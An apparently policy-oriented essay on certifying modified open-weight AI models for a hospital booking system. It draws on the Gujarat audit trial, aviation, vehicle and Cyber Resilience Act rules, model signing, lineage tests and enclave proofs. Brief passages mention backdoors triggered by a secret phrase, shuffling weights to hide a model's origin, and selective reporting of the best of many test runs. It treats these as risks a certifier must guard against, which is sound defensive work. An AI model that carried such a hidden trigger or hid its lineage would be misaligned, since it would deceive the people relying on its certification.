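The case for third-party certification assumes that outsiders report more truthfully. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how far this depends on who chooses and pays the outsider. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) published the trial as a journal article, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, and in a longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*.

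Starting in 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to be recertified by the regulator every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who reported inaccurately.

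Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (then about $200 to $300), while a proper audit cost roughly 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or left the business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the existing system, and the others entered a reformed one.

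| | Existing system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Typical fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Unannounced repeat measurements after a random 20 per cent of visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Second-year fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

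In the existing system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them only just. For one air pollutant, 73 per cent of auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat measurements. In the reformed system, false passes were 80 per cent less likely, a drop of 23 percentage points. This improvement did not come simply from better auditors, because some auditors worked in both systems at once and it remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two.

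Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants reduced pollution the most. In a separate part of the trial, the researchers roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some plants. Inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly.

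Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price, so plants can fund their audits without choosing the auditor or bargaining over the fee.

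### What carries over to AI

The auditors in the existing system were qualified outsiders, and many of them still reported false passes. A modifier that can choose among several testers, and pays the one it picks, creates the same temptation. The hospital should therefore give less weight to the label "independent" on a model's page than to who chose the tester, who paid, whether the fee covered the work, and whether anyone repeated the tests.

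Repeat tests are in some ways easier with open weights. A second laboratory can download exactly the same file without the modifier's permission, whereas a factory's emissions may change between two visits. The checks also need not cover everything. If a certifier falsifies k reports and a supervisor independently rechecks each report with probability q, the chance of rechecking at least one false report is

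1 − (1 − q)^k

If a supervisor rechecks 20 per cent of reports, as in Gujarat, the chance of rechecking at least one of ten false reports is 89 per cent. At a 5 per cent rate, it takes 45 false reports for that chance to reach 90 per cent. A supervisor could therefore deter a certifier who issues many certificates, but would probably miss a single false one. A recheck exposes a false certificate only if the second test is good enough.

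That condition is harder to meet for AI. Pollution has standard units and legal limits, while two honest laboratories may disagree about whether a model's answer was safe. Even the automated judges in Han and Takahashi's audit rarely all agreed. If a supervisor rewarded certifiers for matching the second laboratory, they might learn to predict its judgements instead of making good ones. The requirement would have to specify the test cases, settings and scoring rules precisely enough for a repeat test to be fair.

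Gujarat also had a regulator that could fine or close a plant. The volunteer, by contrast, can decline an audit or upload the file somewhere else, and a truthful report of failure will change little if hospitals keep downloading the model. Random assignment also needs a supply of competent auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors offered to take part than the trial could use, whereas the Code of Practice has to exempt developers who cannot find one.

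### Whether only the developer is competent to test

One objection to outside certifiers is that they know too little. The base developer has the training data, the earlier test results and the engineers who built the model. It may also have more computing power than any university, and experts in risks such as biological weapons, where testing can be hazardous.

The developer's knowledge of the model is a good reason to use its evidence, but not to let it decide whether that evidence is sufficient. The Code of Practice already requires developers to give outside evaluators information, access and resources, so an evaluator can be informed and still independent. That reason is also weaker for derivatives, because the laboratory knows nothing about the hospital's calls and the open weights give an outsider the same access to the file as anyone else.

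Outsiders have also found problems that developers' own results did not show. For example, other researchers broke tamper-resistant defences far sooner than the developers had reported. Developers can report honestly and still miss such problems, because they may not think of the attack that defeats their defence.

The objection is strongest for dangerous capabilities, where a weak outside test could be worse than none if it reassured people. It is much weaker for appointment calls. The hospital's emergency department could write the urgent test cases, the firm could supply its settings and explain its training data, and a university group that neither controls could run the test calls and sign the result.

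## How other industries certify products altered by someone else

Workshops turn vans into ambulances, and airlines install equipment that the aircraft's manufacturer didn't design. Regulators in these industries have long dealt with the hospital's problem, in which one party tested the original product and another wants to use an altered one. The table compares their rules on four points. "Answers afterwards" covers dealing with regulators and correcting faults, but not liability for harm.

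| Altered product | Holds the original approval | Approves the change | Original evidence that still counts | Answers afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft (US) | Usually the manufacturer | Aviation regulator | Findings on the original design that the change leaves valid | Modifier, for the change |
| Vehicle finished by a second manufacturer (EU) | First manufacturer | National approval authority | Approvals of unmodified parts | Each manufacturer, for its own stage |
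| Electrical product containing a recognised component | Component maker | Certifier of the finished product | Component tests, within stated conditions | Maker of the finished product |
| Product based on a certified wireless design | Maker of the source product | Industry association | All wireless tests, if the wireless design is the same | Maker of the new product |
| Medical software with a change plan (US) | Manufacturer | Medical regulator, in advance | The original authorisation | The same manufacturer |
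| Software under the Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturer, often by its own declaration | Modifier, with an outside assessor for some products | Tests of unaffected aspects | Modifier, for the affected part or the whole |

### Adding a change to an existing approval

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, usually to the manufacturer. Anyone else who makes a major change to the design must apply for a supplemental type certificate. *Supplemental Type Certificates*, in the eCFR (the online text of the federal rules), requires the applicant to show that the altered aircraft meets the applicable requirements. The new certificate consists of the original type certificate and the FAA's approval of the change. The modifier can therefore rely on the FAA's earlier findings about parts the change doesn't affect,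 such as the wings, but can't use the approval apart from the original design.

A modifier does not need the manufacturer's consent to obtain a supplemental certificate. However, if it lets someone else use the certificate to alter an aircraft, it must give that person written permission.

Some changes are too large for this procedure. Under section 21.19 of the same rules, the modifier needs a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning. A certifier of AI models could borrow this test, which depends on how much of the old evidence is still useful and needs no threshold for computing power or capability scores. But a certifier who cannot tell which behaviours fine-tuning has changed would have to examine nearly all of them, so nearly every fine-tuned model would count as new.

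An approved change can also conflict with the original design. Before 1998, a contractor added an entertainment system to Swissair's MD-11 aircraft under a supplemental type certificate. In the MD-11's smoke procedure, pilots cut power to the cabin with one switch, but the entertainment system drew power from elsewhere and stayed on. After a fire on Flight 111 killed all 229 people on board, Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that this conflicted with the MD-11's type certificate, although it could not establish that the system's wiring had started the fire. Testing only whether the screens worked would not have revealed the conflict.

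The EU has more detailed rules for vehicles that several companies build in stages. For example, one manufacturer may supply a chassis and cab, and another may add an ambulance body. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a national authority approves the vehicle at each stage. The authority must first make sure that the manufacturers have arranged to exchange documents and information.

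Each approval incorporates the earlier ones. If the ambulance builder leaves the brakes alone, the brakes' earlier approval remains valid. If the builder changes a system enough to require a new test, that test covers only the parts the change modified or affected. The builder is responsible for what it made or added, and for the first manufacturer's work only if it changes that work enough to invalidate its earlier approval.

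The consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, also requires the first manufacturer to keep telling the next one about any change that may affect an approval. A manufacturer that turns an unfinished vehicle into one of a different category must meet that category's requirements too. Earlier certificates still count if they were based on requirements at least as strict.

Both regimes depend on engineers being able to work out what a change affects. A heavier body lengthens a vehicle's braking distance, and an engineer can calculate roughly by how much. Nobody can yet do this for fine-tuning, so if a rule limited retesting to "affected" behaviour, the certifier would have to guess what was affected. Some of the base developer's evidence remains true after fine-tuning, such as its record of what it filtered out of the pretraining data, but a modifier may have fine-tuned the model on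 the same material.

### Parts approved under stated conditions

UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company, "lists" complete products and "recognises" components. It lists a heater after evaluating the whole appliance. It recognises a power supply as a component that another manufacturer will build into something else, and its report sets conditions of acceptability, such as a maximum temperature or a type of enclosure. When UL evaluates the finished product, it can accept the earlier component tests if the product meets those conditions. If somebody alters a listed product after it leaves the factory, UL cannot say whether it still complies until someone evaluates the altered product.

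A certifier could approve a base model in the same way. The certificate might cover one exact file, used in English, with thinking turned on and no adapter attached, in a system that transfers urgent calls to a person. A firm that met these conditions could reuse the laboratory's evidence and test only what it had built around the model, including its instructions and booking tool. It would still need some tests of the complete system, because instructions can change how a model behaves. This works only if the firm doesn't change the weights, because a fine-tuned model is a different component.

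The "separate technical unit" category in EU vehicle law suits adapters. An authority can approve a "component" independently of any vehicle, but it can approve a separate technical unit only for one or more specified types of vehicle. An adapter's certificate would likewise have to name its base file. The same law exempts racks and linings from approval if they only add weight and can be removed without special tools. An adapter is just as easy to remove, but it can change every answer the model gives while it is attached.

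There can be too many combinations of adapters and compression levels to test them all. A base model with 20 adapters and four compression levels has 80 combinations if users attach one adapter at a time, and about 4.2 million (2^20 × 4) if they can attach any number at once. Vehicle authorities have a smaller version of this problem, and they inspect a sample of vehicles chosen to cover differences such as engine, gearbox and body style. Sampling is less reassuring for models because two adapters that are harmless separately may be harmful together. A certifier would do better to test a short list of combinations and state that the certificate covers no others.

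The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry association that owns the "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" mark, offers derivative certification for new products based on certified ones. A company doesn't have to repeat the wireless tests if the Wi-Fi design is the same. For example, a thermostat maker can get this certification by using a certified wireless module. The certificate covers only the thermostat's wireless functions, so the maker can redesign the heating controls without affecting it.

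Few model derivatives could qualify under an equivalent rule, but checking them would be easy. If someone re-uploads the same weights under another name or saves them in another format without loss, a computer can confirm that every number is the same, but the volunteer's quantized copy would fail that check.

### Changes approved in advance

A regulator can also approve a change before anyone makes it. In 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to do this for medical devices, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. For software that uses AI, FDA guidance from December 2024 asks that the plan describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will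 collect data, retrain the software, measure its performance and release updates. If a new version stays within the plan and meets its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The EU AI Act's rule on foreseen changes works similarly.

If the firm's monthly retraining followed such a plan, the result would depend on the training procedure as well as the test. Let f be the chance that a training run produces a bad model, and m the chance that the test misses a bad one. If every good model passes and the firm keeps retraining until a model passes, the chance that a released model is bad is

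fm / (fm + 1 − f)

If one training run in five produces a bad model and the test misses one bad model in twenty, about 1.2 per cent of releases will be bad. Over twelve monthly releases, the chance of at least one bad model is about 14 per cent. If only one run in fifty produces a bad model, the twelve-month chance falls to about 1.2 per cent with the same test. The certifier therefore has reason to ask how often the firm's training fails, even if the firm promises to test every model. Choi and colleagues suggest that a regulator or auditor could make this failure rate an acceptance criterion.

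Section 515C also guards against drift. US manufacturers often obtain clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must be with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under the plan. For AI models, the same rule would stop successive modifiers from each comparing their model with a slightly worse parent.

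The plan covers only the manufacturer's own changes. A laboratory or firm could use one to update its model, but someone else who downloads and retrains the model has not agreed to any protocol. The laboratory could publish a protocol for others, but someone would still have to check that they followed it.

### Altered software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act is the existing law most similar to a scheme for open-weight models because it covers products that anyone can copy, change and republish. But it does not cover alignment in general, so a product could meet all of its requirements and still tell a caller with chest pain to wait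 days for care.

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act (official text on EUR-Lex), anyone who substantially modifies a product and makes it available on the market is treated as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or changes the purpose for which the original manufacturer assessed the product. The modifier takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the Commission's non-binding guidance of 27 July, adds that the modifier does not have to repeat tests on unaffected aspects. Someone who fine-tunes a model would find it hard to argue that they are responsible for only part of it.

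It is unclear how far these rules apply to weights. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". It treats software as free and open-source only if its source code is openly shared and its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Weights are numbers that an optimisation procedure produced, and many developers publish them without the training data or under licences that restrict their use. The definitions do not settle whether a weights file counts as software by itself, or which open-weight models would count as open-source. The rules apply much more clearly to the firm's booking application, which contains ordinary code as well as the model.

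Even if weights do count, the Act may leave nobody responsible for the copy the hospital runs. "Making available on the market" means supplying a product in the course of a commercial activity. The firm sells software to clinics, so it would probably be the manufacturer of its own version. The volunteer gives the quantized copy away, and Orrick explains that a donation link would not by itself make that commercial. Hosting files on an open repository does not by itself make the host a supplier. The hospital uses the copy but does not supply it to anyone. The laboratory could be a manufacturer if it gave away its base model to make money from other services, but that would not make it the manufacturer of the volunteer's version.

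If a company sold the hospital a telephone system containing the volunteer's copy, however, that company would be the system's manufacturer. It would have to exercise due diligence over the parts it had integrated, for example by checking for known vulnerabilities or running extra security tests. If it found a vulnerability in a component, it would have to fix it in its own product and inform the component's maintainer. It would not become responsible for the volunteer's separate compliance, but it would have to make sure the whole system complied. This resembles the UL arrangement for recognised components, and it gives a regulator an identifiable company to deal with.

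The Act also creates the role of open-source software steward, an organisation other than the manufacturer that provides sustained support for specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability. Some software foundations fit this description. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. Stewards may not attach the CE mark to the products they support, and the European Commission notes that they do not face administrative fines under the Act. An organisation that maintained an open-weight model could take on similar duties, receiving reports and publishing corrections without claiming to have certified anyone's derivatives.

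The Cyber Resilience Act treats repairs more favourably than the AI Act does. A security update generally does not count as a substantial modification if it is designed to lower cybersecurity risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged. A similar exception would be riskier for model repairs, which can have side effects like the needless refusals that followed Han and Takahashi's patch. A certifier would need to test a repair before accepting that it was only an improvement.

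### Who can pay for an attestation

A company that builds open-source software into its product often has nobody to ask for proof that the software is secure. Article 25 of the Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes, in which the software's developers, users or other third parties could assess whether it meets some or all of the Act's requirements. According to Recital 21, in the Act's explanatory preamble, manufacturers that integrate the software, users, and EU and national public administrations should be able to start or finance an attestation, as should the software's developers and contributors.

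No such programme appears on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline, which lists measures adopted or planned up to December 2027. Slides from FOSDEM 2026, an open-source conference, describe a study on voluntary attestations as "coming up". The Commission has the power to create these programmes but has not yet decided what an assessor would have to do.

Open-source groups disagree about how the programmes should work. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) presents attestations as a possible source of long-term funding for projects and a way to make manufacturers' checks easier. A project proposal at the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software, says stewards should be able to write attestations themselves. Neag's *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* warns that some forms of self-attestation could upset the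 balance Article 25 was meant to strike. In ISO/IEC's terms, a steward's statement about software it supports would be closer to a declaration than to a certification, since the steward is hardly independent of the project.

The financing idea would transfer well to open-weight models. The volunteer earns nothing from the quantized copy and has little reason to pay for 3,000 test calls. The hospital does have a reason, and it could share the cost with other hospitals running the same file. If a test cost €60,000 (an invented figure), 40 hospitals could split it for €1,500 each. Because users would choose and pay the tester, the tester would also have less reason to please the modifier than the pollution auditors in Gujarat had to please the plants. But a forty-first hospital could use the published result for free, so each hospital may wait for the others to pay. Public funding would avoid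 this problem, which is a good reason for recital 21 to include public administrations.

### Many modifiers and identical copies

Aircraft and vehicle regulators can make approval a condition of use. An aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate to fly, and a new vehicle generally needs approval before anyone can register it for the road. Anyone who modifies one therefore has to identify themselves, submit to tests and keep records. By contrast, someone who modifies an open-weight model can upload it anonymously within minutes, and the licence usually permits this in advance.

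Requiring the base developer and each modifier to cooperate is also impractical because there are so many modifiers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that modifiers may know too little about the base model to identify the risks they create, while base developers cannot predict every modification. They doubt that one set of rules would suit everyone from individuals to large corporations. In vehicle manufacturing, a few companies can arrange to exchange the information they need, but a laboratory whose model has thousands of derivatives would have to publish that information.

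Vehicle law requires manufacturers to give qualified third parties the data they need to test vehicles for non-compliance, including the settings that reproduce the original test conditions. The developer of a base model could follow this precedent by publishing its scoring rules, software versions and settings, and sharing sensitive test questions only with approved testers. A modifier or outside laboratory could then run the same tests on a modified model and make a valid comparison with the original results.

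A copy of a model is easier to check against the certified version than a manufactured vehicle is. A vehicle manufacturer has to keep showing that the vans leaving its factory match the van the authority approved, because materials and workmanship vary. A copied model file either matches the certified file exactly or does not. But faults are harder to correct in models that anyone can copy. Vehicle manufacturers can recall vans because they and the authorities have records of them, whereas a certifier that withdraws a model's certificate cannot withdraw the copies or even find out who has them.

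A certifier of open-weight models therefore has the most influence over organisations that use them, especially when a buyer, insurer or regulator insists on a certificate. The hospital could require one for its whole telephone system. If the system ran the laboratory's base model unchanged, the supplier could reuse the laboratory's evidence under the conditions on the certificate. The firm's fine-tuned version would need its own approval for appointment calls, naming the exact file and settings. The volunteer's copy would have no approval until somebody tested it, and the hospital might find it cheaper to buy a second graphics card and run the firm's version than to pay for that testing.

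## Proving which model a certificate covers and who changed it

If a university group tests the firm's version and certifies it for appointment calls, the hospital still has to check whether the file on its own machine is the one the group tested. If it isn't, the hospital will want to know which model it came from and who changed it. Each question needs its own evidence, because a stranger can supply an exact copy of the tested file, and a well-known company can publish a file under its own name but misstate which model it came from.

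### Fingerprints and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint. Cryptographers designed these functions so that nobody could feasibly construct a second file to match a given fingerprint.

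A fingerprint shows only that two files are identical. An attacker who can replace the model on a download page can probably replace the fingerprint beside it too. A digital signature prevents this because only someone with the signer's secret private key can produce it. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, explains how outsiders can add signed claims of their own. For the firm's version, the process could work like this:

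1. The firm's software computes the hash of every file in the package, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model.
2. It lists these hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest with the firm's private key and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. The university group checks the signature, tests the model and signs a statement of its own. The statement gives the manifest's fingerprint, the requirement and the result.
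4. Just before loading the model, the hospital checks both signatures and recomputes the hashes of the files on its disk. If they all match, the certificate covers those files.

The volunteer's copy fails at step 4 because quantization changed almost every weight, though it may still be very close to the firm's version. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a 4-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B with the original, using a measure on which identical weights score 1. The copy scored 0.998, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Both would fail a hash check. That strictness suits a certificate, because a score of 0.998 does not show what the copy tells a caller with chest pain. The volunteer could sign the copy, and CoSAI recommends a new signature after every fine-tuning or quantization, but the group's certificate would still name the firm's files.

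A valid signature does not show that the signer made the model, tested it or described it truthfully. An insider could have altered the weights between training and signing, which is why CoSAI advises signing as early as possible. Anyone who steals a signing key can use it to sign anything. The signature on a certificate stays valid after the certifier withdraws the certificate, so the hospital also needs an up-to-date list of withdrawn certificates.

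According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model version in its own catalogue since March 2025. When the OpenSSF tool came out, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) noted in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face showed whether an upload matched what its developer had meant to release.

### What model pages say about ancestry

If the fingerprint does not match, the hospital can check the model's page to see which model it was based on. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that it is optional and nobody verifies it.

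The metadata field for a model's parent is usually empty. *TensorDex* (2026) analysed all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found family information for only 25.8 per cent. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3 per cent had none. Uploaders also copy the field from other pages or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) had to filter out models listed as their own parent, and parents given only as a generic name or a local folder.

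The text of a model's card sometimes supplies the missing name of its base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used a very simple method, extracting the model names mentioned in the cards of 2,055 derivatives. The correct base was among them for 54.3 per cent of the derivatives. The other cards named either no base or the wrong one. These studies mostly measure missing information, so they do not show how often a declared parent is false.

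### Testing for common descent

A certifier with both models' weights can test directly whether the models are related. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that the thousands of hidden units in each layer have an arbitrary order. Swapping two units, along with the weights attached to them, doesn't change the model's output. Two models that started from different random weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in the same positions.

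The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same order in both models. If a layer had only four units, the order would match by chance in one of every 24 pairs of unrelated models (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, a chance match is practically impossible.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, including those with a model trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated.

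To hide a model's origin, someone can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning, which defeats this test without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that checks whether two parts of the same layer line up in the same way, because a shuffle has to move both parts together. It still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but unlike the first test, it doesn't give an exact probability of error. Heavy further training and removing whole parts of a model can also weaken tests based on weights, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026). These tests cannot detect distillation, because it copies no weights.

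Bin Adil and Aamir turned several published methods into a free tool that identifies a model's parent. For a 7-billion-parameter model of 15 gigabytes, it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes and takes about two minutes. In a benchmark, it picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. By the formula for clean trials, this result is still compatible with a false-match rate of up to 2.8 per cent. The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merge if the user supplies the likely parents. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

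The tool would be less useful for tracing the volunteer's exact steps. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can change them about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool might show that the copy descends from the laboratory's base model without showing whether the volunteer compressed the firm's version or the original. If the volunteer names the software and settings, the hospital has a simpler check. Many quantization methods involve no randomness, so the hospital could compress the firm's version again and see whether the fingerprints match.

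Similarity alone also does not show which of two models came first. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) infer the order using a third model from the same family. They treat each model as a point in space. The changes that lead from a parent to two of its children usually point in unrelated directions, but from either child, the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the directions from one model to the other two measures this difference (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). If the two changes are equally large and at right angles, the cosine is 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at either child. The model with the lower value is probably the parent.

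This rule got 95.3 per cent of parent–child decisions right across 176 models. But Li and colleagues took the correct answers from Hugging Face's metadata, so errors there could have raised or lowered the score.

Some tests need only a model's outputs, which helps when a firm offers its model through a website and keeps the weights private. Li and colleagues tried one such test on 160 related pairs of models and 2,400 unrelated pairs. It found 146 of the related pairs (91.25 per cent) and made one false match, a precision of 99.32 per cent. At one false match per 2,400 unrelated pairs, a search through three million unrelated models would produce about 1,250 false matches.

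Evidence from outputs is also easier to disturb. *Stemma* (2026) warns that these signals can change with the prompt, the deployment or further adaptation, and *AttnDiff* (2026) adds that paraphrasing can affect signals that depend on generated text. A related method identifies a model by the internal activity behind its refusals. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this signal survives quantization, fine-tuning and merging but is vulnerable to attacks that break alignment. The method could therefore fail on the derivatives a safety certifier would most want to trace.

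A false match can do harm. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, on a measure where unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The group's analysis disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the numbers. *DistDNA* (2026) calls for supporting documents or evidence from the weights before anyone acts on similar outputs, and for a way to contest the finding. A certifier could reasonably use a descent test to question a modifier's account of a model's origin, but even a perfect result would only establish the model's ancestry, not whether it is safe.

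### Proving that somebody ran the test

The university group's signature proves that the group reported a result, but not that it ran the test. If the weights are open, another laboratory can usually check the result by repeating the test. That is harder if the test questions are secret, the computing is expensive or the firm has kept its version private. The group could then run the test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot see into.

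The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, computes a hash of the software as it loads, and signs a report of what is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *Attestable Audits*, in which the signed report also contains the test result and hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone can then check, without seeing the questions, that this model file got this score on this test.

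The same system can quantize a model inside the enclave and sign a statement that links the original's fingerprint to the copy's. If the volunteer had worked this way, the hospital would know which file the copy came from. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an audit of the quantized model could then replace an audit of the full model. That is risky for safety, because the link proves where the copy came from but doesn't prove that the two models behave alike.

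Enclaves now slow models down much less than they used to. Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics card without an enclave, and was about 100 times slower. Newer graphics cards can be included in the enclave. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used one to certify fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation, with less than 11 per cent overhead for common operations. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that well-tuned enclaves run models at almost normal speed.

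The method has also worked between organisations that wanted to keep secrets from each other. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions from the industry group MLCommons, without Google seeing the questions or the testers seeing the weights.

Users of an enclave still have to trust the chip maker and either inspect the software inside or rely on someone who has. Trask and colleagues describe the remaining danger as collusion between the chip maker and the cloud provider. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware and leaks through side channels, such as timing, from their security analysis.

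A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a value that ties the owner to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the owner then produces a proof that those weights gave that output for that input. This takes far more computing than the chip-based method. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. One proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. At that speed, proving 3,000 test calls would take more than 13 days, even if each needed only one proof.

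Proofs for larger models are practical only with shortcuts. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 parts and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. They always included the two parts next to the input and output, and chose the other three at random from the remaining 161. If one of those 161 parts was false, the check had a 1.9 per cent chance of covering it. Their proofs do not hide the weights, and they apply to a version of the model with rounded arithmetic. In a separate test of such rounding, the rounded and original versions agreed on the most likely next token about 85 per cent of the time. A certificate based on this method would have to name the rounded version, which may not be the one the hospital runs.

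Researchers are also trying to prove how someone trained a model, which would document the modifier's change itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computing time for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up timings of separate operations. For now, an enclave is more practical for a derivative of any size.

Both techniques prove that a computation took place, even if the test was poor. The firm could obtain a valid proof that its model passed 3,000 easy calls. It could also run the test repeatedly and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading laboratory that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the one that scored highest. If an unsafe model has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck, ten attempts give it a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. The certifier should therefore fix the test in advance and require a public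 record of every attempt.

### Who made the change

None of these methods identifies the person behind a derivative. Modifiers can identify themselves to different degrees:

| What the modifier uses | What others can check | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous upload | The file's fingerprint | Whether two files have the same author |
| Ordinary account | Which account uploaded the file, if they trust the host | Who controls the account |
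| Verified account | That the host checked a person or organisation | How careful the check was |
| Signing key with no name attached | That one key signed several files, on any site | Who holds the key |
| Signature tied to a verified identity | Who signed the file, on any site | Whether the signer made the change |

A hosting platform can handle most of the signing process for its users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's platform Kaggle that signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account identity, and recorded the signing in a public log. Only authorised accounts could sign for an organisation, so an impostor could not pass off a model as Meta's. The signature proves who controlled the account at the time, but not who trained the model, since anyone can download a file and sign it.

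Whether a certifier should accept a modifier nobody can identify depends on what the certificate covers. If it covers one fixed file, there is a good case for accepting, because the file gives the same test results whoever made it.

Identity matters more when the certifier has to take the modifier's word for something, such as the training data, the number of earlier failed attempts or the procedure for future versions. CoSAI's approach relies on people withdrawing their trust from anyone who signs a false claim, which doesn't deter a signer who can create a new key in a minute. A modifier might also have trained the model to misbehave only when it is given a secret phrase, which ordinary tests would probably miss. A modifier whose identity is known could still do this, but would have more to lose if it were discovered.

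Toh and Jain would tie identification to a model's capability, accepting anonymous use of deliberately limited models but wanting users of more capable ones to be identified. Their proposal concerns access to models, but a certifier could apply the same scale to anyone who modifies a model, asking for more proof of identity as the possible harm increases.

Compulsory names would have drawbacks. A volunteer who removes political censorship from a model may have good reason to hide from a government, and another may simply not want an employer to know about a hobby. A public signing log would increase the risk of exposure, because it could link a person to every model they have ever signed. Open-source supporters might also object. Casper and colleagues count wider research and the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights, and both depend on people being free to modify a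 model without permission. If buyers came to expect certificates and only registered companies could get them, careful volunteers would lose their users to those companies.

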